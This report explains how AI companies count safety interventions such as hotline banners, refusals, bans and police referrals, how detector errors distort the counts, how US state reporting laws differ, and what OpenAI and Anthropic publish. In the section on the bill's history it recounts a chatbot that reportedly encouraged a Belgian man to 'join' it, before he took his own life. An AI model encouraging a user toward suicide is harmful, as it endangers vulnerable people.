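# Public reporting of how often safety interventions activate in AI products

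## What an activation count measures

A *safety intervention* is an action that a chatbot or other AI product takes during use to prevent harm, such as showing a suicide hotline number, declining to answer, ending the conversation, alerting a parent or referring a case to the police. An *activation* is one occurrence of an intervention under a stated counting rule, and an *activation count* is the number of activations in a stated period. Some AI companies already publish such counts. From 2027, three US states will require operators of companion chatbots, which offer users an ongoing social relationship, to report their crisis referrals. A *crisis referral* is a notice that directs a user to a suicide hotline, a crisis text line or a similar service.

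Suppose a user tells Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, that they want to die. A *detector* (the classifier, model or rule that decides whether an intervention should occur) flags the message, and the user sees a crisis referral, in this case a banner with a hotline number. If the company counts these banners, the count rises by one.

### The chain from situation to outcome

An activation count records only how often a product intervenes. For an intervention such as a banner to help someone, the detector must first pick up the user's situation, and the intervention must then reach the person it is meant for and change something as a result.

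Many people in distress never write anything that a detector could flag. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) borrow a model from psychiatry in which people drop out at four points between distress and treatment: recognition, disclosure, referral and access. Some stay silent because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, so an activation count doesn't include them. Risk is also a matter of degree, and a person can move towards crisis and back towards stability within one conversation. Whether someone counts as "a user at risk" therefore depends on a cut-off that somebody chose.

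Claude's detector, a small AI model that scans active conversations, flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, according to Anthropic's post on user wellbeing. The company's published protocol also includes users who want advice on helping someone else in distress. A novelist, a worried brother and a person in crisis can therefore each add one to the count without any malfunction. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says that Anthropic would rather offer support that nobody needs than miss someone who could use it. That seems sensible for a banner the user can dismiss, but it makes the number of banners a poor guide to the number of people in danger.

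The count also depends on the display rule. After the banner appears, it does not appear again for about two hours, so an hour of despairing messages adds as much to the count as a single one.

Delivery is easy to overlook with a banner, which appears on the user's screen, but alerts to parents can arrive late or not at all. In tests of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that alerts about suicide or self-harm frequently arrived more than 24 hours later. In 2026 it found that the teen version often alerted parents late or not at all, according to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, which relays a Reuters story. Parents who have not linked an account to their teenager's receive no notification whatever happens in the chat, as Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT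 for Teens* points out. In a count of outgoing alerts, one that arrived a day late would still be a full activation. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this because the public does not know how long notifications take or how often they fail, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

Finding out what happens to the person afterwards is even harder. Anthropic doesn't send the helpline the conversation or any account details, so the helpline worker who answers has no record linking the call to a banner. A company could count taps on the link, but it wouldn't know from that whether the person called or whether the call helped.

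How a chatbot refers a user to help also matters, and an activation count does not record it. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one provider personally connects the patient with the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. They doubt that a system gives adequate support when it cuts off the conversation and prints a hotline number. A chatbot that does this and one that stays with the user while suggesting the hotline would each add one crisis referral to the count.

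### The kinds of safety intervention

Other interventions have chains of their own, and they differ in what sets them off, who notices them and where a counter could sit.

A *refusal* withholds an answer, either because the model declines or because a filter blocks the output. When the model declines, the refusal is part of its ordinary reply, so a company that wants to count refusals needs a separate way to recognise them. One message can also count as both a refusal and a crisis referral. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that when a user asks for instructions for suicide or self-harm, ChatGPT should refuse and also show local crisis resources.

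With *routing*, a different model takes over the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said this model applies safety guidelines more consistently. The user doesn't have to do anything and may not notice the change.

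A *break reminder* suggests that the user pause. OpenAI shows these reminders during long sessions, so a count of them would mostly reflect how long people use the product.

A product can also *end the chat*. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* provides for interrupting conversations with its chatbot Pi that could encourage suicide or self-harm, and OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone keeps fixating on violence. Claude can also end some chats, but ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* reports that Anthropic developed that feature as part of exploratory work on the model's own welfare. A total of "ended chats" across companies would therefore combine interventions meant to protect people with one meant to protect the model's possible welfare.

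Some interventions alert somebody outside the conversation. OpenAI sends *parental alerts* when a small team of reviewers sees signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats. In *Introducing parental controls*, the company accepts that it will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, because it prefers this to silence. Its *trusted-contact alerts* are a similar feature for adults. The user nominates a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If the automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may contact this person. Reviewers then assess the situation, with a target of under an hour, and OpenAI sends the contact a short message, without any excerpt from the chat, only if the reviewers share the concern. A company could count the automated flags, the notices to users, the reviews or the messages to contacts.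 These could give four quite different numbers for the same week of use, and any of them might be reported as "trusted-contact activations".

The most severe interventions are account bans and police referrals. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how staff assess each flagged account or conversation in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users can appeal bans, so a ban count may need correcting after publication. Police referrals and crisis referrals mostly concern different people. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police.

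### Detector errors in 1,000 conversations

*Prevalence* is the true share of users, conversations or messages that involve the situation a detector targets. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the detector catches. *Precision* is the share of the detector's flags that are true cases. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. In the invented figures below, every flagged conversation produces exactly one hotline banner.

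| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User at risk | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| User not at risk | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Prevalence here is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The detector catches 16 of the 20 people at risk, so recall is 80%. It wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 5%. Of its 65 flags, 16 are correct, so precision is about 25%.

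People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate, and the table shows why this is a serious mistake. The detector correctly classifies 95% of harmless conversations, yet three out of four banners go to people who are not at risk, because there are so many harmless conversations that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the true cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test for it is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, then among 10,000 people it will probably find the one who is ill, but it will also flag about 100 who are well.

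OpenAI adds that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. A stricter detector would not show the novelist the banner, but it would probably also miss a few people who only hint at what they mean.

The activation count is 65, although only 20 people are at risk and the detector found 16 of them. In its logs, the company sees only the bottom row of the table, which is 65 flagged conversations and 935 unflagged ones. To fill in the rows above, somebody has to read and judge conversations, including many that the detector did not flag.

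### Prevalence estimates, test scores and incident counts

Readers could mistake other published safety figures, such as *prevalence estimates*, for activation counts. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This figure corresponds to the 20 in the table, and OpenAI did not say how many hotline notices those users saw. Prevalence estimates still depend on a method of detection, and OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially as its definitions and measurements improved. A revised definition could raise the estimate without changing the number of banners shown.

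Companies also publish scores from tests run before release. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of multi-turn test scenarios. The single messages were synthetic, and Anthropic ran these tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives on its public site. More importantly, the tests grade Claude's replies, whereas the banner comes from a separate system, so Claude could score 100% even if the banner never appeared. OpenAI deliberately chooses test cases that are likely to provoke bad answers, and it cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

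An *incident* is an event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred, whether or not a safeguard activated. In February 2026, a ChatGPT user allegedly killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI had banned the user's account the previous June, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised that the company had not alerted the police. A count of account bans would include the ban as a safeguard activation but would not show the shooting, which belongs in a count of incidents.

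Most activations would not be followed by an incident even if the product had done nothing. Saltz and Leibowicz cite Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. So even if every flag correctly identified someone at high risk, the number of flags would not equal the number of lives saved.

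### Why a high count is ambiguous

Suppose a second product also reports 65 hotline banners per 1,000 conversations, but 70 of its users are at risk, and its detector catches 56 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the other 930. Most of its banners reach people at risk, whereas most of the first product's banners were false alarms. A third product has the same 70 users at risk and the same 9 false alarms, but its detector catches only 28 people, so it reports 37 banners. On a chart of activation rates, it would appear to have the fewest users at risk of the three products, but it leaves 42 at-risk users without a hotline number.

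A high count can mean that many people are at risk, that the detector is good at finding them, or that it raises many false alarms. It can also mean that the company has lowered its threshold for acting. For example, in mid-2025 OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to police, while its own investigations staff argued for far more, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company reported over 200 referrals for that quarter alone, without giving a number of users or conversations for comparison. Between those two periods, OpenAI had strengthened its protocols, and it said that it would now refer an account like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case. Some of the increase probably comes from that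 change, but the two figures are not enough to determine how much comes from a rise in dangerous users, better detection or more false alarms.

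## What the law requires chatbot operators to count

California, Oregon and Washington all require chatbot operators to count crisis referrals. California's law, Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), came first, in October 2025. Oregon and Washington passed theirs in 2026. The three laws differ in which products they cover, where the figure appears and what else an operator may report with it.

### California's annual count

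SB 243, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), applies to every "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, research or technical assistance, along with some video game characters and some voice-activated speakers.

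A general assistant such as ChatGPT is probably covered, because the test is what the system can do, not how the company markets it. Trade groups including TechNet objected to this in July 2025, asking whether a model that conducts a mock job interview would be meeting a social need. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, that people form intense attachments to general-purpose chatbots too, and cited a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. The legislature later added the exclusion for research and technical assistance, but that exclusion covers only bots that have no other use. A court could still read the definition more narrowly, but until one does, a company with a popular general assistant would be unwise to assume that it has nothing to report.

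Section 22602 of the state's Business and Professions Code creates the duty to refer. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. Under that protocol, when a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", the operator must send a notification that refers them to a crisis service. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, and the section sets no minimum severity.

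Beginning July 1, 2027, Section 22603 requires each operator to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notifications it issued in the preceding calendar year. The operator must also describe its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation and for preventing prohibited chatbot responses. The office then posts data from the reports on its website.

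The first report therefore covers 2026, and an operator that starts logging referrals in 2027 will have no figure to put in it. If an operator replaced its detector during 2026, its figure will be the combined output of both detectors.

The count includes only notifications issued "pursuant to Section 22602", and it can be hard to tell which ones qualify. If a man worried about his sibling asks Claude for advice and sees Anthropic's banner, he has not expressed suicidal ideation himself, so the banner arguably falls outside the legal count even though the company's logs record it like any other. An operator could report every banner or try to remove those that the law did not require. Removing them would follow the wording more closely, but someone would have to judge which users were speaking about themselves.

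The geographic scope of the count is similarly unclear. The definition of an operator refers to users in California, but the sentence about the count does not, so one company might report its Californian referrals and another its worldwide total. The section also does not specify whether ten banners shown in one evening count as ten referrals or one.

### What the California report leaves out

Under subdivision (b), as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22603*, the report "shall include only the information listed in subdivision (a)" and may not contain identifiers or personal information about users. The word "only" makes this broader than a privacy rule, because it also excludes totals that identify nobody if they are not listed there.

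The list does not include the number of users, conversations or messages, so the report has no *denominator*, the amount of use by which a reader could divide the count to get an *activation rate*. The list also omits recall, precision and false-positive rates. An operator might describe its detector's threshold as part of a protocol, but a measured error rate is a test result, and a cautious lawyer would probably leave it out.

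A hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a year that issues a referral in one of every 1,000 would report 100,000 referrals. Another with one million conversations that issues a referral in 20 of every 1,000 would report 20,000. On the state's website, the first service would appear to have five times as many crises as the second, although its referral rate is one-twentieth as high. Readers would need usage figures from another source to compare the rates.

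Subdivision (b) restricts the report filed with the office. A company can still publish its user numbers, error rates and counting rules on its own site. Filing a bare total complies with the law, but a company that wants people to understand the figure should publish this information on the day it files.

Subdivision (d) adds that an operator "shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although the required report contains no such measurement. The requirement may apply to the detector that triggers the referrals, but the section doesn't specify this, and it names no method, test or minimum accuracy. Clinicians measure suicidal ideation with questionnaires that researchers have validated on patients, but that validation doesn't show that a classifier reading chat messages is accurate. The safest reading is that an operator should have its own evidence that its detector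 works, even though it can't include that evidence in the report.

### How the bill came to count referrals

The bill that the Assembly committee considered in July 2025 would have required operators to report two other numbers: how often they detected users exhibiting suicidal ideation, and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicidal ideation or actions. Operators would also have had to submit their platforms to regular audits by an independent third party and publish a summary of the results.

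The first number would have counted the detector's flags. In the earlier example, every flag produced a banner, so the count would have been 65 under both the draft and the enacted law. In a real product the two counts can differ, because a banner may fail to load or the display rule may suppress it. If an operator reported 65 detections and 50 referrals, readers would know to ask about the other 15 cases. They could not learn of those cases from the referral count alone.

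The enacted wording, "referrals issued," is better than the draft's "detected suicidal ideation" in one respect. It describes something the product did, which the company can look up in its logs. Many readers would have taken the draft count for the number of suicidal users, even though it would have included false alarms.

The loss of the second number is harder to defend. It would have measured how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and the chatbot's behaviour is what first alarmed legislators. The committee's analysis recounts the case of a Belgian man who took his own life after a chatbot reportedly encouraged him to "join" her in paradise. A referral count could be zero in such a case. The draft measure would still have needed repair, because it counted gently asking a despairing user about suicidal thoughts together with encouraging a user to die, which would have penalised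 a response that crisis counsellors use deliberately. The operator would also have needed a second detector to tell the two apart in the chatbot's messages.

Audits would have let an outsider check the count. The trade groups argued that annual reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. Committee staff answered that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detected self-harm and directed users to help, so they presumably tracked how often this happened. That answer is fair on the cost of counting flags but weaker on the chatbot-initiated count, because a company can log every hotline banner without searching its model's replies for mentions of suicide. Staff conceded that audits would add costs but wrote that companies should not be "grading their own homework".

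The legislature dropped all three requirements before the final votes. One analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 243* file still lists the two ideation counts and the audits, while a later legislative analysis lists crisis referrals instead. The Senate gave final approval on September 11, 2025, by 33 votes to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, blamed pressure from the technology industry for a "heavily watered down" law, as The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reported. The drafts are consistent with his complaint on reporting, but they do not show who asked for which change.

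### Oregon and Washington

Oregon's SB 1546 covers fewer products than California's law. The enrolled text, which is the version both chambers passed (Oregon Legislature, *Senate Bill 1546*, 2026), defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition requires all three, so a general assistant that never asks unprompted emotional questions could fall outside it and still have to report to California. Washington's House Bill 2225 (HB 2225) is closer to California's approach, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026), because its definition also depends on what a chatbot is capable of.

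Section 1(5) of Oregon's enrolled SB 1546 requires a chatbot operator to post its report "on a publicly accessible website". Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* correctly describes online publication. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* instead describes annual reports to the Oregon Health Authority, a state agency, and cites Section 4, which the enrolled bill doesn't have. The error probably comes from the bill's history. As introduced, the bill directed operators to report to the health authority, which would have published a summary, according to an early staff summary from the Oregon Legislature. An amended version of the bill replaced the agency with the website.

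Oregon therefore has no central list. Anyone who wants to compare operators has to find each report, and no agency is responsible for checking whether any are missing. The Oregon law bars personal information from the report but does not limit the report to listed items, so an operator can include its user numbers and error rates with the count. California's subdivision (b) forbids this.

The Oregon report is due by December 31 each year and covers the previous calendar year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the first report, due that December, would cover 2026, before any operator had made a referral under the law. The public may not see the number of referrals for 2027, the first full year under the law, until December 31, 2028.

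Washington's first-year count is a problem too. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* notes that it is unclear whether operators should include referrals from before the law took effect. The count is part of a broader disclosure about the operator's safety protocol, which must appear on the operator's website and on any mobile or web platform that offers the chatbot (Mayer Brown, 2026). The required disclosure is described as "including" the safeguards and the number of referrals, so an operator should be free to add a denominator as well.

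Washington's law also covers a broader range of self-harm than California's. Operators must have reasonable methods for identifying expressions of self-harm "including eating disorders", according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. If a user describes starving herself and receives a referral, that referral might therefore belong in Washington's count but not clearly in California's. A company that publishes the same total in both states may be wrong in at least one.

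| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Systems designed to simulate a relationship in three listed ways | Defined by capability, as in California |
| What a user must express | Suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Ideation or intent concerning suicide or self-harm | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders |
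| Where the count appears | Filed with the Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data | A publicly accessible website | The operator's website and app |
| Room for a denominator | No | Yes | Apparently yes |

People injured by a violation can sue in all three states. California and Oregon set minimum damages of $1,000 per violation. Washington sets no minimum, according to LexBlog, although the Future of Privacy Forum's chart lists statutory damages for Washington instead of Oregon. These lawsuits are a poor way to correct a count, because it is hard to see who could show an injury from a wrong total on a website. A user who never saw a hotline number might be able to show one.

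### What Adam's Law adds

On September 10, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill even though Raine's parents are suing the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Most of the law's duties begin on July 1, 2027, the same day as the reporting duty under SB 243.

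The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), amends Section 22602 but keeps its referral duty. It does not change Section 22603, so California's requirement for an annual count is unchanged. The new law adds a stronger intervention for children who the operator determines pose a credible and imminent threat to their own life or safety. The operator must notify a parent through a linked account or give the child a streamlined way to reach a crisis line, but no provision requires it to report how often it does either.

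Adam's Law brings back independent child safety audits. An operator that admits children must have one by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot, whichever is later. It must have another every two years, and before any substantial modification that its risk assessment associates with greater risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

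These audits will not verify the referral count, because they cover compliance with Adam's Law and the counting duty is in a different chapter of the code. But the auditor must describe the testing behind the operator's safety measures, which could provide information that the count lacks. For a crisis detector, those tests might measure recall and false alarms. The public would see only a high-level summary, and the full report is confidential once the Attorney General obtains it.

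An earlier version of the bill provided for an annual public report by the Attorney General and access for researchers to anonymised audit data, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Neither is in the enacted text, although GovBuddy's summary of the bill still mentions the annual report. The auditor's duties depend on another bill, AB 1405. The enacted text has two versions of the audit section. The one that applies if AB 1405 fails contains its own rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury.

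The new law also requires operators that admit children to let third parties report incidents involving a child safety risk directly to them, and requires the Attorney General to set up a separate channel for consumer complaints by January 1, 2028. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes an incident mechanism "overseen by the Attorney General", but the law does not require operators to pass on the reports they receive or publish how many they receive.

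### Other bills and federal law

California may yet require a more informative count. AB 1988, a bill that the Assembly's privacy committee considered in April 2026, would require operators to pause a conversation when a user credibly expresses intent to harm themselves or others for the second time within 72 hours. The conversation would stay paused until a human moderator had reviewed the case and documented a decision. Beginning in 2028, operators would report annually on these pauses to the Office of Suicide Prevention (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988 (Pellerin)*, 2026). Because a person would review every pause, an operator could work out how many were justified, which it can't do from a log of automatic banners.

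Baker Botts counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in 2026, so more laws may require operators to keep counts. New York's law on AI companions, however, requires operators to refer users in crisis but does not require an annual count.

Federal action could also override state laws such as SB 243. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. The order proposed exempting state child safety laws, but SB 243 requires operators to count referrals to users of every age, and it is uncertain whether that exemption would cover it.

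### Referral counts and serious incident reports

A separate California law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the act limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control over a model or from the theft of its weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model.

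Article 73 of the EU AI Act has a lower threshold for harm, since a single death can qualify. It applies to providers of AI systems that the act classes as high-risk, and a companion chatbot is not high-risk merely because people confide in it. The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

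Suppose a teenager in California tells a chatbot that she wants to die, sees a hotline number and calls it. Her case adds one to the operator's annual count but is not an incident under SB 53 or Article 73. Suppose another teenager there hints at the same intention, the detector misses it, and he dies that night. His case is not counted and would not normally meet SB 53's definition of an incident, and Article 73 would not apply to a death in California. If the operator knows that the conversations led to his death, Adam's Law requires it to notify a parent, where practicable, and to keep the relevant records for at least three years. The law does not require the operator to report the death to the state.

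## What AI companies have published so far

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a yearly total of crisis referrals, which the three states will require. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) links to its suicide and self-harm protocol but doesn't say how often the protocol led to a banner. Both companies have published figures on other interventions, or on the situations that call for them. The table gives the latest figures from these two companies only. Meta, Character.AI and xAI may have published figures too.

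| Event counted | Latest figure | Period | Denominator | Error rate | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | "A given week" in 2025 | Weekly users | No | Separate figures for psychosis or mania and for emotional reliance |
| OpenAI: teenagers who stop within five minutes of a break reminder | Nearly half | Not reported | Teen conversations with a reminder | No | None reported |
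| OpenAI: police referrals | Over 200 | July–September 2026 | None | No | No |
| OpenAI: child-exploitation reports | 126,597 | January–June 2026 | None | No | Reports and pieces of content |
| Anthropic: child-exploitation content reported | 5,005 | July–December 2025 | None | No | No |
| Anthropic: banned accounts | 1.45 million | July–December 2025 | None | Only appeals and reversals | No |
| Anthropic: sessions in which Claude Fable 5's safeguards switch models | Under 5% | Around launch, June 2026 | Sessions | False alarms acknowledged | Average only |

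Every row gives either a percentage with no count or a count with no total, so readers cannot work out how many teenagers saw a break reminder or what share of ChatGPT's users OpenAI referred to the police.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The 0.15% is one of six prevalence estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025. The company also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Its estimates for possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania were 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Its estimates for potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages.

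The two suicide figures have different denominators and also count different signs. The user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes hints, and thoughts of suicide without a plan. Someone who writes "nobody would miss me" might therefore count toward the message figure but not the user figure. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't give the number of messages per person in crisis. Some press coverage, such as Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, treated the signs as the same.

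Even where the definitions match, the share of users is likely to be higher than the share of messages. If a user sends 50 messages in a week and one suggests mania, the user counts as showing signs of mania, but only one of the 50 messages does.

The three user figures also cannot simply be added together, because OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of sign. The share of users with at least one could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to 0.37%, if they do not overlap at all.

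False alarms can inflate both prevalence estimates and counts of banners. Suppose 0.05% of users show explicit signs of suicidal intent, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The company would measure about 0.15%, three times the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can significantly affect its numbers, but it does not give the precision or recall behind them.

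OpenAI also estimated how much an update to its model had reduced the share of replies in real traffic that fell short of its own standards. The estimated reduction was 65% in conversations about suicide and in those about psychosis or mania, and about 80% in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 65% reduction could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The standard also leaves room for disagreement, since clinicians judging whether replies were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

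OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be directly comparable with these because its tools keep changing. If it published a lower figure next year, such as 0.10%, it could largely determine whether fewer users were in crisis by running the old and new methods on the same week of traffic.

### Break reminders for teenagers

In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to The Indian Express, in nearly half of the teen conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes of the reminder. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures work, but the coverage mentions no comparison with similar conversations without one.

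Without that comparison, the "nearly half" figure shows very little about the reminders, because some of these conversations would have ended in the same five minutes anyway. The reminders may have had no effect, if about half of the chats long enough to trigger one would have ended in that time regardless, or a large effect, if most would have continued for another hour.

OpenAI could measure the effect of its break reminder by withholding it from a small random share of eligible conversations and logging when it would have appeared. If 47% of teenagers stopped after a reminder and 40% stopped without one, the reminder would account for about 7 stops in every 100 conversations. Such an experiment would be hard to defend for a suicide hotline notice, but it seems acceptable for a break reminder.

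OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) announced more frequent reminders for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts a conversation as a success when it ends soon after any reminder, showing more reminders raises the success rate even if teenagers don't leave any sooner. With a reminder every five minutes, for example, every conversation that reached its first reminder would end within five minutes of one.

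The report's other figures describe how teenagers use ChatGPT. They spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours without a break. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) adds that over 80% of those with such long sessions made at least one request related to learning, though a single homework question is enough to count. Neither outlet mentions a count of parental alerts, although Common Sense Media published its 2026 tests of those alerts on the same day.

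### Reports of child exploitation

The longest series of figures covers reports that companies send to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse that passes them to the police. In the table below, a dash means the figure is missing, not zero.

| Half-year | OpenAI: reports | OpenAI: pieces of content | Anthropic: pieces of content |
|---|---|---|---|
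| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | – |
| July–December 2024 | – | – | 421 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 613 |
| July–December 2025 | – | – | 5,005 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | – |

OpenAI's figures for 2024 come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and the newest come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, the number of child exploitation reports rose 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content rose only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in the first period and about one in the second. OpenAI may have changed how it groups material into reports or begun to find a different kind of case. Someone who saw only the number of reports would overestimate the increase in content.

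Unusually, OpenAI explains some of its counting rules. Its total of 126,597 reports is not a count of offenders, because the company may submit several reports about the same user or image, and the total includes supplementary reports that add information about egregious cases.

Anthropic's figure rose eightfold between the first and second halves of 2025, and its detection methods changed over the same period. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which finds only material someone has already catalogued. By January 2026, its description also included classifiers, which can recognise new images. Some of the increase probably comes from better detection, but the published totals do not show how much.

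Comparing the two companies is even harder. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 times as much content as Anthropic. However, OpenAI has said that it reports users' requests for abuse material as well as uploads, according to Briefly, while Anthropic describes its system as detecting what users upload. Neither company reports its total relative to its number of users or images.

The totals also don't show whether the recipient could act on the reports. According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, NCMEC received more than 133,000 reports in 2025 that indicated a link to generative AI but contained too little information to determine how the technology was used.

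In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a new classifier for abuse images. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that in early internal evaluations, it cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones. OpenAI added that the flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, because if 52 flags contain as many true cases as 100 did before, precision almost doubles. OpenAI's figures are consistent with a rise in precision from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 87%. After such a change, a company's count of flagged images would fall by almost half, but its count of confirmed images would hardly change.

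### Account bans and appeals

Anthropic is more open about bans. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic (2025), then 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second half.

The last increase may not reflect a rise in dangerous use. In August 2025, Anthropic attributed its bans to violations of its Usage Policy. The January 2026 edition also lists violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its policy on supported regions. The total could therefore include people who used Claude from an unsupported country as well as people who tried to build a weapon. Anthropic may have banned people for such reasons earlier without saying so. Without a breakdown by reason, readers cannot tell how many of the 1.45 million bans were safety interventions.

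Appeal outcomes are the closest thing to an error rate in any of these disclosures. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. That is about 0.12% of all bans in the period, but it may understate the error rate because only about 3.6% of bans led to an appeal. Anthropic overturned about 3.3% of the appealed bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, about 47,000 bans in total would have been mistaken.

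The real number is probably between the two, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Even that is a guess, because appeal reviewers can be wrong too, and some of the reversals may concern bans from an earlier period. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having people review a random sample of bans, appealed or not.

OpenAI provides less information. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists account terminations, warnings and other penalties and explains how to appeal, but gives no totals for any of them.

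### Safeguards that switch models

Only one figure in the first table is an activation rate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that route some requests, including some about cybersecurity, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said these safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests because it tuned them to be cautious.

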